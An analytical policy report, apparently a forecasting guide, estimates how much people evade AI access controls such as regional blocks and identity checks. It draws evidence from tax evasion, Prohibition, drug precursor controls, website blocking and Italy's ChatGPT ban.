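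AI rules create similar thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, which gives its developer extra duties. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, argue that developers can make their models more capable while staying below such a threshold. Chipmakers have also designed chips to fall under export limits. Measuring how developers respond to the European threshold would be hard, however, because there are so few models to study. Pistillo and Villalobos count only about 20 above it at the end of 2024, whereas tax researchers can draw on thousands of returns.

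Anthropic's 50 per cent ownership limit could also produce bunching, which would show up as an unusual number of companies with stakes at or just below 50 per cent. Equal joint ventures are common anyway, so a researcher would have to compare that number with the one from before September 2025.

### Applying the model to AI access

For an AI user, the counterpart of the tax is the value of the restricted model over the best alternative that she can freely use. Call this *v*, measured over a month. Let *k* be the monthly cost of getting around the control, *p* the chance that the provider closes her account that month, and *L* what she loses in that case besides access to the model. If she gets no benefit in a month when the provider catches her, circumvention is worthwhile when

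(1 − *p*)*v* − *pL* > *k*

Suppose a freelance programmer in an unsupported country would earn $200 a month more with the restricted model than with the best open-weight one. Getting access costs her an extra $60, and there is a 10 per cent chance that her account will be closed, which would lose her the month's extra earnings and $50 in unused credit. Her expected benefit is $180 minus $5, or $175, which leaves her $115 ahead after the cost of access. If the chance of closure doubled, she would still be $90 ahead. The provider would have to catch 56 per cent of such users every month to reduce her expected gain to zero.

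Suppose a better open-weight model comes out and *v* falls to $70. Her expected benefit drops to $58, just under the cost, so she stops circumventing and switches to the new model. Circumvention has fallen without any change in enforcement, but leakage is the same because she still uses a model for the same work.

This makes *v* the first quantity to estimate, and it will differ widely between users. The extra amount that excluded customers pay resellers is one source of evidence, since anyone who pays it must value the difference at least that much. The customs data suggest that circumvention may respond weakly to *v* until *v* covers the fixed cost, and then rise steeply. A reseller who bears that cost for many customers would make the rise begin at a lower *v*.

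A provider's own monitoring is like a tax audit. To get evasion nearly as low as it is for wages, the provider would need records from someone else who sees the transaction. Payment firms know where a customer's card or bank account comes from, cloud companies know who rents their computers, and resellers know who buys from them.

These records are more useful when the third party gains from keeping them honestly. An authorised reseller that could lose its contract has some reason to report accurately. An unauthorised one makes its money from excluded customers, so it is more like a shopkeeper who takes cash and gives no receipt. A payment firm may have no stake, but it sees who pays, who may not be the person using the model. Similarly, a cloud company knows its own client but may not know the client's customers. A forecaster should therefore not expect any of them to bring evasion down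 to 1 per cent. As with taxes, though, evasion seems likely to be lower where an independent party reports the transaction than where the user is the only source.

### When no penalty reaches the evader

Tax evasion is a gamble because the evader can end up worse off than if she had paid. Many AI users, especially those abroad, risk losing little more than their account. If the penalty is zero, Dhami's condition for evasion reduces to 1 − *p* > 0, and trying is worthwhile unless detection is certain. The main deterrents are then the money and effort that circumvention takes and the interruption when an account closes. Penalties can still deter resellers and exporters in a country that enforces the rule, so they behave more like taxpayers than their foreign customers do.

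Detection also has less lasting effects on AI users than on taxpayers. A tax authority that catches someone knows her name, can demand back taxes and can watch her more closely. A provider that closes an account may not know who was behind it, and the same person may return under another name. With a 10 per cent monthly chance of closure, only 28 per cent of accounts stay open for a year, but the share of users who still have access could be much higher. A forecaster should therefore measure how long people go without access, as well as how many accounts the provider closes.

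The model also fits large organisations poorly, because it describes one person who dislikes risk and gambles with her own income. A company or state agency can spread its use over many accounts and treat closures as an ordinary expense, so the chance of losing any one account may hardly affect its decision.

Conscience may also restrain AI users less than taxpayers. People may pay taxes partly out of a sense of duty to their own country, and someone excluded by a foreign company's terms may feel no such duty. If so, tax evasion rates would be too low a starting point for predicting evasion by AI users, even where the gain and the chance of detection were the same.

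## Estimating how a ban's effect changes over time: evidence from alcohol, drugs and medicines

An excluded user's gain from evasion and her risk of getting caught usually change after a ban begins. Suppliers find new sources, prices change, and users learn where to buy. A leakage figure is therefore incomplete without a date. A forecaster needs to estimate how far use will fall at first, how fast it will recover, and where it will settle.

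### Alcohol under Prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks from January 1920 to December 1933. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates consumption from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime, because nobody kept a full record of illegal sales. It estimates that consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level at the start of the ban, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent of that level over the next several years.

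These figures suggest that the ban permanently reduced drinking by about a third. But Miron and Zwiebel also found that consumption was virtually the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, and returned to roughly its old level only over the following decade. If the difficulty of buying alcohol had still been holding consumption down in 1933, drinking should have risen quickly once the ban ended, though low incomes during the Depression may have prevented that. Or people may have got used to drinking less, in which case the ban had a lasting effect through habit.

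The statistics behind such estimates are also flawed. Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, fall soon after people drink less, because the liver can partly heal, but they may take years or decades to rise after people drink more. A researcher who relied on them could therefore see the initial drop in drinking and miss much of the later rise. Arrests for drunkenness respond faster, but they also depend on how strictly the police enforce the law.

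Later work found much smaller effects. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concludes that Prohibition reduced drinking only modestly and may even have increased it. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compares states and finds that state-level bans had little effect on cirrhosis deaths. It adds that federal anti-alcohol policies from before 1920 may have contributed to a decline that was already under way, so an estimate that ignores this decline could overstate Prohibition's effect. Miron also worked on the earlier paper, so one researcher's estimates of the same ban range from a large early fall to almost no effect.

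### Shortages of drug ingredients

Researchers have better data on methamphetamine, because American police and hospitals recorded its price, its purity and the harm it did. In mid-1995 the authorities shut down a company that was diverting ingredients to illegal producers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price tripled, purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half. The price returned to its original level within four months, but purity and hospital admissions took about eighteen months to get close to their original levels.

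The length of the disruption therefore depends on how it is measured. The price recovered in four months, but hospitals were still seeing fewer patients then, so a forecaster who looked only at the price would underestimate how long the disruption lasted. Purity eventually recovered completely. According to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *CY 2023 Methamphetamine Annual Report* (2025), the seized samples that its chemists analysed in detail were 95.5 per cent pure on average.

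The 1995 shortage is famous partly because it was so large, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical control. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls on drug ingredients and judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. A forecaster who knew nothing else about a new control of this kind would give it about a 38 per cent chance of having a clear effect. The effective controls worked for between a few months and at least seven years.

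That 38 per cent is a rough starting point. Twenty of the 26 studies took place in the United States, and 23 concerned methamphetamine. In seven of the 26, Giommoni and colleagues saw a high risk that some other change at the time had affected the results. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* mentions temporary heroin shortages in Australia in 2000 and Western Europe in 2010, but says it is not clear what caused such reductions when other efforts had no similar effect.

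### A curve with three parameters

A simple curve can turn the three estimates into a forecast for any date:

use after *t* months = *b* − (*b* − *a*) × 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

Here *a* is the level use first falls to, *b* is the level it settles at, and *h* is the number of months use takes to recover halfway from *a* to *b*. Both *a* and *b* are percentages of what use would have been without the ban.

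Past cases can suggest a value for *h*. If methamphetamine had regained 90% of its lost purity after eighteen months, *h* would be about five and a half months. If its price had fallen back by 90% of its rise after four months, *h* would be just over one month.

Suppose an AI company starts to enforce a regional block. Use by the excluded customers falls to 40 per cent of what it would have been without enforcement, then recovers and settles at 70 per cent. Half of the recovery happens in the first three months. The table shows this forecast beside two others, each with one parameter changed.

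| Months after the drop | *h* = 3, *b* = 70% | Slower recovery: *h* = 6 | Higher final level: *b* = 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 55% | 49% | 63% |
| 6 | 63% | 55% | 74% |
| 12 | 68% | 63% | 82% |
| 24 | 70% | 68% | 85% |

After two years, doubling the recovery time changes the forecast by only 2 percentage points, while raising the final level, *b*, changes it by 15. Forecasters looking that far ahead should therefore put most of their effort into estimating *b*. Data from a control's first few weeks help little with this, because they are consistent with many different final levels.

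AI use is growing so fast that it matters whether a block is compared with use before it or with what use would have been without it. If use in the blocked country would otherwise have doubled within a year, holding it to 68 per cent of that level would still leave it 36 per cent higher than before the block. A journalist who saw only the growth might report that the block had failed, although it was preventing about a third of use.

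The curve also starts at the lowest point, which may come some time after the ban begins. In the study of age checks on pornography sites, the fall in viewing was larger in the second month than in the first. Existing stocks can also delay the drop. A provider can cut off an account immediately, but a company that already owns restricted chips can keep using them after sales stop.

A smooth curve may not fit later changes either. A new reseller could suddenly restore access, and a round of account closures could reduce it again. The long-run level may also keep changing. For example, compliance with Australia's age limit for social media has fallen over time, and improving open-weight models may draw users away from the restricted service. The curve is most useful as a first estimate, which the forecaster can adjust for events she expects.

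### Why supply recovers, and when it does not

When a ban removes some suppliers, the others can't meet the demand and the price rises. The higher price rewards the remaining suppliers and attracts new ones. As new suppliers enter, the price falls until it just covers the new cost of supply, which includes the risk of getting caught.

This is why the initial fall in use can differ so much from the lasting one. Suppose the price elasticity of use is −0.5, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in price reduces use by about half a per cent. If a shortage triples the price, use falls to 3<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 58 per cent, of its original level. If new suppliers can then operate at a cost 50 per cent above the old price, use recovers to 1.5<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 82 per cent. The initial fall depends on how much of the existing supply the ban removes, and the lasting fall depends on how much more the replacement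 supply costs.

A neighbouring market can keep that replacement cost low. Between 2004 and 2006, American states restricted sales of medicines containing an ingredient used to make methamphetamine. Giommoni and colleagues report an estimate by the economists Freylejer and Orr that such controls raised domestic producers' costs by 114 to 190 per cent. But users could switch to methamphetamine from Mexico, so prices rose by only 30 to 35 per cent near the Mexican border and 40 to 55 per cent in the areas farthest away. Imports cancelled 62 to 83 per cent of the price rise that would otherwise have occurred.

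Enforcers can mistake this kind of replacement for success. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a law that required a prescription for these medicines. They found fewer small drug laboratories but no effect on the price of methamphetamine, and concluded that production may have moved out of state. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no fall in arrests or poisonings after the Czech government tightened its rules on ingredients. Organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved in the market. An AI company that closes the accounts of many small resellers could similarly leave their customers to a few large ones that are better at avoiding detection.

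Supply recovers more slowly when producers can't replace what the control takes away. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that this is why controls on cocaine and heroin ingredients have tended to last longer than those on methamphetamine, whose producers can change their methods and move more easily. After a 2006 US rule on a chemical used to make cocaine, the share of Americans who reported using cocaine in the past year fell by 32 per cent, with little or no recovery in eight years of data. The reviewers call some of these results remarkable and want further evidence. They point out that if the rule disrupted production in South America, other countries that import cocaine from there should have had a similar shortage.

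A concentrated supply chain makes a large initial drop more likely. Shostack, in *It's hard to change a market*, quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's conclusion that the 1995 operation succeeded because so few companies supplied the ingredients. But the market recovered within about eighteen months. Closing a reseller that serves most of the excluded customers in a country could likewise cause a sharp fall in use, followed by a recovery as other resellers take over. To judge how long the fall will last, a forecaster needs to know how hard the reseller is to replace, as well as how large it is.

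### When users move to something more harmful

The supply of OxyContin, a prescription opioid painkiller, could not recover at all because only one company, Purdue Pharma, made it. The pills released their dose slowly, and people who misused them often crushed them to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced them with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) report in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Heroin deaths, which had changed little for a decade, more than tripled over the same period.

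Alpert and colleagues compared states to find out whether the new pills caused that rise. Before the change, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island, so the new pills should have affected some states much more than others. Until 2010, heroin deaths followed almost the same path in states with high and low misuse, but afterwards they rose faster in the high-misuse states. Each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse led to an estimated 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people.

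Alpert and colleagues estimate that the change explains as much as 80 per cent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This figure is less certain than the comparison between states, because it depends on predicting what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and there was no such state. They found no net fall in total overdose deaths, although that estimate is imprecise.

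Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used the timing instead. They tested dates from 2009 to 2011 and found that the trend in heroin deaths most likely changed in September 2010, one month after the reformulation. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downward break at that time, so a general change in prescribing is an unlikely explanation.

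Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pills prevented. They found no statistically clear change in the trend of opioid and heroin deaths combined, but they could have missed a modest improvement, so the replacement may have been less than one for one. When they divided the states into four groups, the combined death rate grew more slowly after the switch in three of them. The exception was the group where both heroin and oxycodone, the active ingredient in OxyContin, had already been common. The harm from substitution therefore seems to have depended on how easily people could find heroin.

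A fairly small number of people who switch can cancel the benefit from a larger number who stop. Suppose a share *c* of users stop because of a ban, and a share *m* move to a substitute that does *r* times as much harm per user. Total harm rises if

*m* × (*r* − 1) > *c*

If 30 per cent of users stop and 10 per cent switch to a substitute, the ban increases total harm only if the substitute is more than four times as harmful as the banned product. If 10 per cent stop and 30 per cent switch, a substitute 1.4 times as harmful is enough.

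Suppliers can also cause a shift to stronger products. During Prohibition, a smuggler could hide a given amount of alcohol more easily as whiskey than as beer. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* cites price increases of more than 700 per cent for beer and 270 per cent for spirits, which would have cut the price of spirits relative to beer by more than half. The institute is a libertarian think tank, and its figures are hard to reconcile with Miron's suggestion that Prohibition may not have raised alcohol prices by much. However, the argument about concealment does not depend on the exact figures.

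Restricting a drug does not always push people to a more harmful one. Giommoni and colleagues found no evidence that controls on drug ingredients led people to take other drugs instead. Heroin was an unusually close substitute for OxyContin, and it was also cheap and dangerous.

For the same thing to happen with AI, people would need easy access to a substitute that could do the task they wanted. Using the substitute would also have to be more harmful than using the restricted system, perhaps because it refuses fewer dangerous requests or because nobody monitors it, as with an open-weight model on a private computer. The extra harm from people who switched would then have to exceed the harm avoided when others stopped.

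These conditions will hold for some uses but not others. An attacker who had to switch to Kimi K3, which made much less progress than the leading American models in the simulated network attack, might do less damage, even with nobody monitoring its use. A lonely teenager doesn't need a leading model for company, so she could easily end up with a chatbot that is just as engaging and has weaker protections. A forecaster should therefore estimate *r* separately for each kind of use.

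### What a partial or temporary reduction is worth

A ban can still reduce harm after an illegal market recovers, though people often treat the recovery as proof that the ban failed. If Prohibition kept drinking 30 to 40 per cent below its earlier level, it prevented a great deal of illness while it lasted. A partial reduction may likewise justify an AI control if the aim is to reduce total use.

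A temporary reduction can also be valuable. In the methamphetamine case, hospital admissions fell by half and took about eighteen months to return to their previous level. If they rose at a steady rate, the shortage prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. Giommoni and colleagues argue on similar grounds that even a short disruption can substantially reduce harm. With AI, a temporary reduction can also serve as the adaptation buffer that Toner describes.

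The curve shows how much of the benefit is temporary. In the regional-block example, use settles at 70 per cent of its normal level, so the block prevents 30 per cent of use, or 3.6 months' worth every year. The deeper fall at the start prevents another 1.3 months' worth in total. If use recovered completely from the same initial drop at the same speed, the block would prevent 2.6 months' worth in total.

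The effect may also differ for new users. Alpert and colleagues could follow deaths for only three years after the OxyContin change, and most of the people affected in that period were already misusing the drug. They suggest that the new pills could do more good in the long run by deterring people who had not yet started. A block on an AI service might also have more effect on people who have never used it than on those who already depend on it for work. Forecasters can allow for this by estimating separate curves for existing and new users, since the share of new users will grow over time.

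## Forecasting evasion of regional blocks

Regional blocks on AI services have a close precedent in website blocking, where an internet provider refuses to connect its customers to particular sites. In both cases the service keeps running elsewhere, so someone who appears to be in another country may still be able to use it. Researchers have tracked internet users before and after website blocks in Britain and China, and a forecaster can base most of her initial estimates on these studies. There is less evidence on AI services, and the measurements below date from 2023 and 2024.

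### Blocking one site and blocking many

British courts have ordered the country's six largest internet providers, which had 98 per cent of the market, to block piracy sites. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compares three rounds of blocking. The first, in May 2012, covered only The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site in the country. The second covered 19 video sites in November 2013, and the third another 53 a year later.

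Each block applied to the whole country at once, which left no unblocked region for comparison. Danaher and colleagues instead compared people by how often they had visited the blocked sites beforehand. The more often people had visited, the more access they lost, and those who had never visited lost none. This is difference-in-differences, as in the study of age checks, but it compares degrees of exposure to the block instead of a treated and an untreated group.

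The data came from software on panel members' computers, which recorded visits to a blocked site even when the person used a VPN. The researchers had individual records for 24,620 people in 2014, but for the earlier blocks they had only averages for ten groups of users, sorted by previous use.

| Block | Visits to the blocked sites | Other piracy sites | VPN sites | Paid legal services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
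| 2012, one site | Down 80–95% | Torrent sites up | Up | No lasting change |
| 2013, 19 sites | Down 80–90% | File-hosting sites down, torrent sites unclear | Up | Up 8% |
| 2014, 53 sites | Down 88% | Down | Unclear | Up 7–12% |

The increases in the last column apply to people who had used the blocked sites, and they are small in absolute terms. In 2014 these people averaged about 0.2 extra visits a month to services such as Netflix.

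Danaher and colleagues attribute the pattern to the effort of finding another site. A user who loses one piracy site usually knows another. If the block covers the others as well, she has to find an unfamiliar site, learn how it works and risk picking up malicious software, so a paid service starts to look like less trouble. They also considered whether a larger block works by frightening people. Fear should have reduced every kind of piracy, but in 2013 visits fell at file-hosting sites and not at torrent sites. Some of the blocked sites were directories of links to the file hosts, so losing them would have made those files in particular harder to find. The difference supports the search explanation, but only by ruling out fear as an alternative.

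The comparison between the three blocks is weaker evidence than the comparison within each one. Netflix launched in Britain in January 2012, so people who lost access to The Pirate Bay that May had a much less established legal alternative than people who lost access to 19 sites eighteen months later. Some of the difference in effect could come from better legal services rather than the number of sites blocked. The effect was also not clearly larger for the block of 53 sites than for the block of 19. The film industry's trade association gives unrestricted funding to the research initiative behind the study, although the researchers say they worked without outside control.

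It is also unclear how much of the lost use moved elsewhere in 2012. Monthly visits to The Pirate Bay by its heaviest users fell from 231 to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose only from 80 to 103. At face value, these figures imply that about a tenth of the lost visits moved to other torrent sites. But one visit can yield many downloads, the researchers may not have counted visits to copies of the blocked site, and people selected for very heavy use in one period tend to use less in the next even without a block.

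The follow-up lasted three months in each case, so users may have found new sites after it ended. Danaher and colleagues list two earlier examples that give reason to expect this. After the authorities shut down Kino.to, a popular German site that linked to pirated films, new link sites replaced it. After Sweden strengthened its anti-piracy law, music sales rose by 36 per cent for six months and then returned to normal when enforcement slackened.

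### Habit and demand

The British panel shows what people do when they lose access to something they already use. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) instead reports a field experiment in Beijing, where the block had been in place for years. Of the 1,800 university students recruited, a randomly chosen group received free tools for bypassing China's internet censorship for 18 months. Nearly half of that group never used the tools, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

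The tools were free, so price can't explain this, and Chen and Yang doubt that fear does either. They gave some of the students incentives to visit Western news sites for four months, and after the incentives ended those students still spent 435 per cent more time on foreign news. By the end, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students were paying to keep their access. The students appear to have underestimated how much they would value the sites until they tried them.

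The experiment measured demand for political news, and demand for a tool that helps with coursework could be much higher. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that everyone behind a block is trying to evade it.

People can respond very differently when a block interrupts a habit. On 29 September 2014 the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which already had many users in the country. In a sample of posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. About 53 per cent therefore carried on, and they had to circumvent the block to do so. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China. Some of the 53 per cent will have had a VPN already, and people who tag their location may not be typical, but the jump in downloads shows that many were new to circumvention.

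Chen and Yang note that people who got around China's block on Instagram used the same tools to visit other blocked sites, such as Twitter, for the first time. On the day of the block, people in mainland China opened Twitter accounts at more than six times the previous rate. Forecasters therefore shouldn't treat blocks on several AI services as separate events, because someone who gets around one block has already learned much of what they need to get around the next.

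The Open Technology Fund, which supports work against internet censorship, lists a low probability of punishment as one of the conditions for this kind of response. AI users abroad usually face little risk of punishment from the provider, though their own government may be less lenient.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best-known natural experiment on a blocked AI service took place in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. Users regained access about four weeks later. Three papers have used the episode to study programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and their findings conflict.

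The most quoted result comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), finished within three weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban. They compared programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France and reported that Italian output fell by around 50 per cent for two working days, then recovered.

The 50 per cent fall in output covers only software releases, which are finished versions for others to download, and only programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 2.4 per cent. The sample contained roughly 960 such Italians, so the estimate amounts to about 12 fewer people publishing a release each day. Three broader measures of activity showed no statistically significant change, and neither did any measure for programmers who listed no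 organisation.

A year later, the same researchers replaced that paper and its 50 per cent figure with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced programmers became slightly more likely to produce something, and Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

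Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a third answer. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks and counted new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes. Output fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban. It fell most, by 15 per cent, among the least experienced quarter of users, the reverse of the 2024 finding.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the length of the study, since a few days may be too short to show the effect on software projects. But when they cut the ban period to its first week, their results hardly changed, which casts doubt on this explanation. The papers also differ in their comparison countries, their definition of an inexperienced user, and how they measure activity. One mostly measures whether a programmer did anything on a given day, while the other measures how much. Any of these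 differences could contribute to the disagreement, and no one has yet run both methods on the same data.

Two studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban disagree about which alternatives Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both and conclude that nobody could have switched to them. GitHub Copilot, a paid programming assistant, remained available. Bonabi and colleagues looked for signs that people had moved to it by comparing projects in programming languages it supported with projects in languages it didn't, but the ban had a similar effect on output in both.

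The evidence on circumvention is more consistent but less direct. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches in Italy about VPNs rose by 52 points on an index scaled to each country's own searches, and the effect faded over the next three days. Over the week, use of the less detectable form of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, rose by about 9 per cent, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. People evidently looked for a way around the ban at once, but the search data don't show how many succeeded, and a rise of 52 index points doesn't mean that 52 per cent of users searched for a VPN.

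None of this shows what share of Italian users kept using ChatGPT, and the output figures don't either, because different rates of circumvention can produce the same fall in output. Suppose that losing ChatGPT cuts a programmer's output by 20 per cent. Average output would fall by 6 per cent if 30 per cent of programmers had been using it and all of them stopped, or if 60 per cent had been using it and half of them circumvented the ban. Italy is therefore good evidence of how quickly people react to a block, but poor evidence of how many circumvent it.

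### ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI does not offer it

China, Russia and Iran have never been on OpenAI's list of supported countries. In ChatGPT's early months, opening an account required an IP address and a phone number from a supported country. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for traces of ChatGPT in preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them) to estimate how many scientists in the excluded countries used it anyway.

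The researchers, like others, had noticed that ChatGPT overuses words such as "delve" and "intricate". To build a detector, they took thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT's launch, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. They then ran it on preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover fields from physics to medicine.

The detector flagged between 2 and 4.5 per cent of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, nearly all presumably in error. On arXiv it made more of these mistakes with papers from supported countries than with papers from excluded ones, so the errors would tend to hide a gap between the two groups rather than create one. It also beat two commercial detectors on 70 papers whose authors had declared that they used AI. Bao and colleagues wrote the polishing instructions themselves, though, so if scientists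 in different countries ask for different kinds of help, the detector may catch some of them more often than others.

By August 2023 the detector flagged 12.6 per cent of preprints. The paper's summary gives use as "7.7% higher" in restricted countries, which must mean percentage points. Use in supported countries was 11.07 per cent, so a rate 7.7 per cent higher would be only 11.9 per cent, and the two groups could not average 12.6 per cent. A gap of 7.7 points puts restricted countries at nearly 19 per cent. China, which supplied more than 80 per cent of the restricted countries' preprints, was at 22.3 per cent.

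The gap also varies by source and date. After adjusting for subject and month, Bao and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 points for the biomedical preprints and 2.2 points for arXiv, for the period to March 2024. There was no significant gap in either during the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. The gap appeared before Baidu's Ernie Bot opened to the public at the end of August 2023, but the later data include months when Chinese users could legally use Ernie Bot instead.

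Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science. Their data show that much use continued despite the block, but not how much there would have been without it, which a leakage estimate requires. Scientists who must publish in a foreign language benefit more from a writing assistant than native speakers do, so use in China might have been even higher without the block. If Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT for 35 per cent of their preprints had it been freely available, the block prevented more than a third of that use, even though the rate in China was still twice that in supported countries.

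The researchers tried to address this by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was again higher in the restricted countries, by 2.2 points. This helps, but it assumes that Chinese and South Korean scientists would want ChatGPT equally. The measure also counts brief access as evasion, since polishing one abstract takes a few minutes, perhaps on a colleague's account. It therefore can't show whether a company could have got the steady, large-volume access needed to build a product.

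OpenAI tightened the block in July 2024, when it began cutting off API requests from unsupported countries. According to Bao and colleagues, it did so because it kept detecting such requests from China. Jiang interviewed seven developers in China on the first full day for *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs*, and all seven still had access through VPNs or third-party services. Jiang's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, also got through in its own test. We can't estimate an evasion rate from seven people who agreed to discuss their workarounds, and one day is too soon to judge a block. Developers were also planning to move to Chinese models, which would count as substitution.

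All these AI cases predate the ownership rules and identity checks that providers now use, and the Italian and preprint data come from a time when ChatGPT had few serious rivals. They show how people responded to a simple block on a new product. A user blocked in late 2026 faces more obstacles but also has better alternatives.

### Choosing a starting estimate

A forecaster can estimate evasion of a new regional block by starting with how much the excluded people already depend on the service, then considering how many close substitutes the block also covers, and then adjusting for the effort circumvention takes. The figures below give the share of earlier use that continues through circumvention after people have had a few weeks to adapt. They are judgements based on a handful of cases, and the ranges are wide because the cases differ.

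| Excluded people | Starting estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Regular users with no close substitute | 50% | 35–70% |
| Regular users with a close substitute still open to them | 30% | 10–60% |
| People with little habit of using the service | 10% | 2–25% |

The first row is based mainly on Instagram, whose users could not easily take their followers elsewhere. In the second row, the low end comes from British piracy sites, which kept between 5 and 20 per cent of their visits. The high end comes from the American age checks, where complying sites kept up to 59 per cent of the time people spent on them, even though large rivals stayed open. The third row is based largely on the Beijing students. The 23 per cent who eventually paid had first received months of encouragement, so that figure is probably near the upper limit for people without a habit. For people who had never used the service,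 the percentage applies to the use they would have taken up without the block.

These estimates assume that circumvention takes about as much effort as installing a VPN. If the user also needs a foreign phone number, a foreign bank card or an identity document, the estimate should be lower, but no study has measured by how much. One way to judge the reduction is to estimate how many people value the service enough, compared with the best alternative, to justify the added effort and expense. In Bao and colleagues' data, a phone-number requirement did not stop scientists who had a strong reason to get in. Intermediaries can also complete the difficult steps for a fee, as they do when they resell accounts.

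Suppose a company blocks its model in a country where regular users account for 90 per cent of use and occasional users for 10 per cent. Comparable models from other companies remain available there. The starting estimate is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10, or 28 per cent of use. If three-quarters of the remaining use moves to the rival models, substitution adds 54 per cent, and total leakage is 82 per cent.

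If all the comparable providers block the country together, regular users have no equivalent service to switch to, so the estimate for circumvention rises to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10, or 46 per cent. If only a quarter of the remaining users move to weaker models, that adds about 14 percentage points, and leakage falls to 60 per cent. The wider block is more effective even though it produces more circumvention, so a company that counted only evaders would wrongly judge it less effective.

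These are shares of use. If the regular users make up 30 per cent of all users, only 16 per cent of people circumvent the first block.

People seem to adapt to a simple block quickly. Chinese users were downloading VPNs on the day Instagram was blocked, and Italian searches for VPNs had largely subsided by the end of the first working week. The recovery time *h* is therefore probably days rather than months. But evasion can become harder again later. Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017, which made them harder to get than they had been when Instagram was blocked.

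## Forecasting evasion of identity checks

An identity check tests who is using a connection, whereas a regional block tests where the connection comes from. An excluded person can still keep her access if the provider never checks her, if she passes the check by deception, or if someone who passed it honestly shares his access with her.

A forecaster needs separate estimates of how many people a provider checks, how many pass falsely and how many borrow or buy access, because these have different causes. The number checked depends on what checking costs, how many customers the provider would lose and what penalty it risks by not checking. The number who pass falsely depends on how good the check is and what it costs to defeat. The number who borrow or buy access depends on whether the provider can tell that the person using an account is not the one who opened it.

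Let *u* be the share of excluded users whom the provider never checks, *f* the share of checked users who pass falsely, and *s* the share of the remainder who get in through someone else. Then

share that keeps access = *u* + (1 − *u*) × [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*]

Suppose the provider never checks 50 per cent of excluded users, 20 per cent of the others pass falsely, and 10 per cent of those who fail borrow access. Then 64 per cent of excluded users keep access. A better check that halved false passes would reduce that only to about 60 per cent, whereas checking everyone would reduce it to 28 per cent. The gain from checking everyone would probably be smaller than this, because the newly checked users would have a reason to look for a way past the check. If the false-pass rate rose to 30 per cent and the borrowing rate to 20 per cent, 44 per cent would keep access.

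### Australia's age limit for social media

Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. A platform that fails to do so risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and children may still watch anything available without an account.

The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the limit took effect and again in March and April 2026. According to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share with an account on at least one of the ten platforms fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The share who had used a platform in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent.

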